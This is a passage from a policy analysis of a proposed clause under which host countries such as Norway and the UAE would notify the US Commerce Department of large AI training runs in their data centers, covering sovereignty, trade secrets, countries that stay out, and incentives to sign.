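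Sovereignty also matters to host countries. Emirati officials at the March meeting wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards, but also to preserve the UAE's right to make its own decisions, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Emirati officials accepted the security reasons for US export controls but were frustrated by how Washington applied them. A reporting duty in Norwegian law should be easier to accept than one in a US chip license, because the company would answer to its own government. Norway could also keep the right to withhold a notice that threatened its security.

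European data protection law, which Norway also applies, shouldn't be a major obstacle, since the notices would name companies and not people. Trade secrets are harder to protect. American developers might be willing to share their training plans with Norwegian officials but not with Emirati ones, because G42, which has links to the Emirati state, is building its own AI business. In the Emirates, the operator could notify Commerce directly and give the host government only the total number of chips in use.

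### Hosts that stay out

Data centers are a large business for these countries. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Just before the November rule, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The stalled deals show how costly uncertainty about American rules can be for a host country. But the investors were worried about smuggling investigations and possible US chip restrictions, so the figure doesn't show that a short report on American customers would scare anyone away.

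If Norway signed the clause and Sweden didn't, a Swedish data center could advertise that it reported to nobody. Most developers would have little reason to care, since one notice would add almost nothing to the cost of a $144 million rental, but secrecy would matter more to some. If US law already required developers to report their own runs, moving to Sweden would help only a developer that planned to break that law.

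If all five countries in the earlier example of a split run had signed the clause, Commerce would receive notices from Norway, Finland and Sweden covering 42,000 of the 50,000 chips. The British and Portuguese leases are too small to report. Without Sweden, Commerce would know about 32,000 chips, which at 40 percent efficiency could still perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. If Finland stayed out as well, Commerce would know about only Norway's 18,000 chips and might conclude that the run was below 10²⁶ operations. A developer that used only countries outside the agreement would avoid these notices.

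The United States could encourage countries to sign by combining the agreement with the chip-license condition. Data centers in countries that signed would receive American chips without a license, while those elsewhere would have to promise to report before getting the same treatment. Norway would then have a reason to sign, though it could fairly complain that it already had license-free access to the chips.

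US threats might work faster but would be hard to justify. Stan reported that the November rule allows Commerce to impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Those penalties are for countries that help Chinese companies get around US controls. Norway wouldn't be helping anyone evade those controls if it declined to report an American company's legal rental.

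Any offer based on chips becomes less attractive as alternatives improve. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships could become prototypes for deals with other countries. It also warns that time to make such deals may be running out as China improves its chips and builds more cloud infrastructure abroad.

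A group of countries could also adopt the clause together, so that none has to go first. One possible forum is Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. At its June 2026 summit, the UAE joined 35 countries in a statement on AI opportunities, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. Agreeing to report one another's developers would be a much larger commitment, and the United States would have to be ready to make it too.
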